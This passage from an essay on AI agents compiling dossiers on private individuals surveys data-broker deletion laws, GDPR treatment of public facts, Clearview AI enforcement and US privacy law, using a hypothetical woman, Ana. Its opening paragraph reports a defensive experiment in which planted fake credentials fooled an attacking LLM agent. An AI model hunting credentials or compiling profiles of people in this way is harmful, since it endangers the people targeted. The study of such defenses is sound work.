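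Decoys have done better in computer security. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which defenders planted fake passwords and keys for an attacking agent to find. The agent retrieved a fake in 55 of 110 valid runs and reported one as genuine in 30. In ten runs it called some item a decoy, but in five of those it still presented another planted value as real.

The difference probably comes from how much the defender controls. A network's owner controls almost everything an intruder sees there, and a fake key doesn't get in the way of legitimate users. Ana controls very few of the pages that mention her. If she gives a false home town, the agent can check it against race results, an old school newsletter and her cousin's photographs.

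### Data brokers and California's deletion platform

Data brokers collect personal information and sell it to people who have no connection with the person it describes. Some run people-search sites, while others sell shopping records or phone location data to larger buyers. The agent that Paleka and colleagues built could query such databases, so removing someone's records from them may limit what agents, as well as older services, can find about that person.

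Removing records from data brokers by hand is tedious because each broker has its own form, and a record can return when the broker buys a new file. California passed the Delete Act in 2023 to deal with both problems. Its deletion platform, DROP, opened to residents in January 2026. Residents verify that they live in California and make one free request, which goes to all of the more than 500 registered brokers. Since August 2026, brokers have had to collect new requests at least every 45 days. They must delete the matching records and keep deleting any new ones that arrive.

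The penalty is $200 per request for each day of delay. A broker that ignored 10,000 requests for a month would owe about $60 million. From 2028, brokers must also pay for an independent audit every three years.

The platform has large gaps. It doesn't cover information from public government records, such as property and voter files, which often contain the home address a stalker wants. It also doesn't cover a shop's records of its own customers, and credit bureaus follow separate rules. Criminals who trade stolen data won't register. Deleting a broker's records doesn't remove copies it has already sold. Brokers also have to match each request to their records, so someone who moved or changed her name to escape a stalker may have to submit both old and new details to make sure they find everything.

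Vermont, Texas and Oregon require brokers to register but offer no comparable deletion system. New Jersey protects a narrower group more strongly. In 2020, a gunman who had researched a federal judge killed her son at the family's home. The state then passed Daniel's Law, which lets judges, prosecutors, police officers and their families demand that companies remove their home addresses and phone numbers within ten business days. Brokers have challenged the law as a restriction on speech. It doesn't cover a physiotherapist in hiding, who needs it at least as much as a judge does. Most American states do offer stalking victims a substitute postal address, which keeps their real one out of some public records.

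A 2024 federal law bars brokers from selling sensitive data about Americans to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, or to companies they control. A Justice Department programme that took effect in 2025 restricts bulk sales further. Both can fail if a buyer in a third country resells the data, though sellers now have a legal reason to ask who the customer is. Federal regulators also proposed in 2024 applying the credit-reporting law to many more brokers, but withdrew the proposal in May 2025.

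### Public facts in European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the United Kingdom's similar version protect personal data even after it has been published. An organisation that compiles public facts about someone needs a legal basis. Without consent, it will usually rely on legitimate interest. That means it must have a lawful purpose that requires the data, and show that the person's interests don't outweigh that purpose. An insurer that suspects fraud could probably justify reading a claimant's public posts about his accident, but could hardly justify investigating his sister's divorce.

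Stricter rules apply to data about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. They exempt facts that a person has "manifestly made public" herself, but this doesn't help someone who compiles what others posted. In a Lithuanian case in 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the rules also cover sensitive facts that a reader can deduce, such as a man's orientation from his partner's name. Agents make deductions all the time. If an agent concluded from the parish newsletter that Ana was religious, it would be handling sensitive data even though no page stated her faith.

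An organisation that gets personal data from a source other than the person concerned must normally tell that person within a month. It may skip this if telling them would take disproportionate effort or seriously undermine the purpose, as it might in a fraud investigation. Poland's regulator rejected the disproportionate-effort argument in 2019, when it fined the business information company Bisnode about €220,000 for failing to inform more than six million people whose details it had taken from public registers. Bisnode had contacted about 90,000 people, and more than 12,000 of them, or about 13%, objected. This suggests that a fair number of people who appear to consent don't know their data is being used. The disproportionate-effort argument also gets weaker as agents improve, because emailing someone takes less effort than compiling a dossier on them.

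The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household activity, such as keeping an address book. The Court of Justice set limits on this exemption in 2003, under an earlier law, in a case similar to Ana's. Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish parish volunteer, had made a web page about her colleagues that mentioned one had injured her foot. The court held that publishing such details to the whole internet was not a household activity. Ana could therefore object to the newsletter if her parish were in Europe.

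Her former partner might still claim the exemption for a file that he shows to nobody. But according to the GDPR's preamble, companies that provide the means for household activities remain subject to the law, so the company behind his AI assistant could have duties that he doesn't. It is unclear how much the company would have to do, because data protection law developed around organisations that decide what to collect, whereas here the user chooses the target and the agent chooses the sources.

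Each European country has to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression, and the exemptions for journalists vary, so the same dossier on a minister may be easier to defend in one country than in another.

These rules can be hard to enforce against face-search firms. Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs from the web so that customers could identify a person from a picture. Regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview argued that European law didn't apply to it, and the regulators had great difficulty collecting the fines. A British tribunal overturned another fine in 2023, but in October 2025 a higher tribunal agreed with the regulator that it had jurisdiction. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that build face databases by scraping images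 indiscriminately. The ban doesn't clearly cover an agent that compares a few photographs of one person.

### American limits on companies and agencies

An Illinois law requires companies to get consent before they collect a person's faceprint, and it lets people sue companies that don't. In 2022, Clearview settled such a suit by agreeing to stop giving most private companies and individuals anywhere in the United States access to its database. The European fines had not led to such an agreement, but Clearview had American customers and assets, so it couldn't ignore an American court.

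The United States has no general federal law like the GDPR. State privacy laws, including California's, mostly exclude public records and information that people have made public themselves. Stricter laws would face First Amendment objections, since the Supreme Court held in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) that creating and sharing information can count as speech. The Court's protection of practical obscurity limits only what federal agencies release.

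American law focuses on certain uses instead. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a company that sells background reports to employers or landlords must take reasonable steps to ensure accuracy and correct mistakes. An employer who plans to reject an applicant because of such a report must first give her a copy. Ana would need this protection if a dossier falsely claimed that she had inflated her qualifications. But an employer who runs an agent himself may not be buying a report from anyone, and then he might have no duty to show her what the agent found.

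Some laws limit what government agencies can compile about people, as well as what they can buy. The Privacy Act of 1974 forbids federal agencies to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, for example by attending a protest, unless a statute or the person allows it or the record falls within authorised law enforcement work. The law enforcement exception is wide. The act also covers only citizens and permanent residents, so it doesn't protect foreign students whose posts an agency reviews. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop agencies buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate didn't take it up. Montana adopted a similar rule for its own agencies in 2025.

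The table compares how the two systems treat people who might compile a dossier on Ana.

| Who compiles it | Under European law | Under American law |
|---|---|---|
| A former partner, for himself | Possibly exempt as household activity, though stalking is a crime | Privacy statutes rarely apply, though stalking is a crime |
| An employer with its own agent | Needs a legal basis and must normally inform her | Few limits on reading public facts |
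| A people-search site | Must normally inform her and consider her objection | Must delete some records if she lives in California |
| A foreign face-search firm | Faces fines that regulators may fail to collect | Faces lawsuits in states such as Illinois if it does business there |
| A police force | Must follow separate data protection rules for police | Needs a warrant for some records but can read or buy many others |

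### Whom the rules can reach

Ana can do little by herself beyond deleting her own posts and asking her clinic, running club and parish to change theirs. She can't remove a page she doesn't know about. Chen and colleagues say publishers are generally reluctant to delete pages that promote or record their work. A legal right to erasure strengthens a request for deletion, as it did for the volunteers the researchers helped.

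Data protection and broker laws work best against organisations with an address, a bank account and a reason to stay in business, and these organisations also do most bulk profiling. 爱范儿 suggests that lawmakers should pay more attention to large-scale automated collection of public information. A rule could, for example, require anyone who profiles more than 1,000 people a year to register, inform those people and correct mistakes. It would cover recruiters and brokers but not someone who profiles a single person, such as a man interested in one woman, and it would need an exception for the press.

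Ana knows his name, however, so a court can order him to stay away from her and, in some places, to stop trying to find her. It is hard to prove that he is still searching, because a search leaves no trace that she can see. If the court could require his assistant's provider to disclose what he had asked, those records would protect her, but a court could also seek the same kind of records about a reporter's source.

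Members of an anonymous forum are harder for the law to reach, and a foreign intelligence service is harder still, but the law can reach some of the companies that supply them. If a broker stops selling current home addresses, forum members, spies and former partners can no longer buy them there, and the broker doesn't have to tell these buyers apart. Banks, creditors and people serving court papers sometimes need a current address, but they can explain why and wait a day for the answer.
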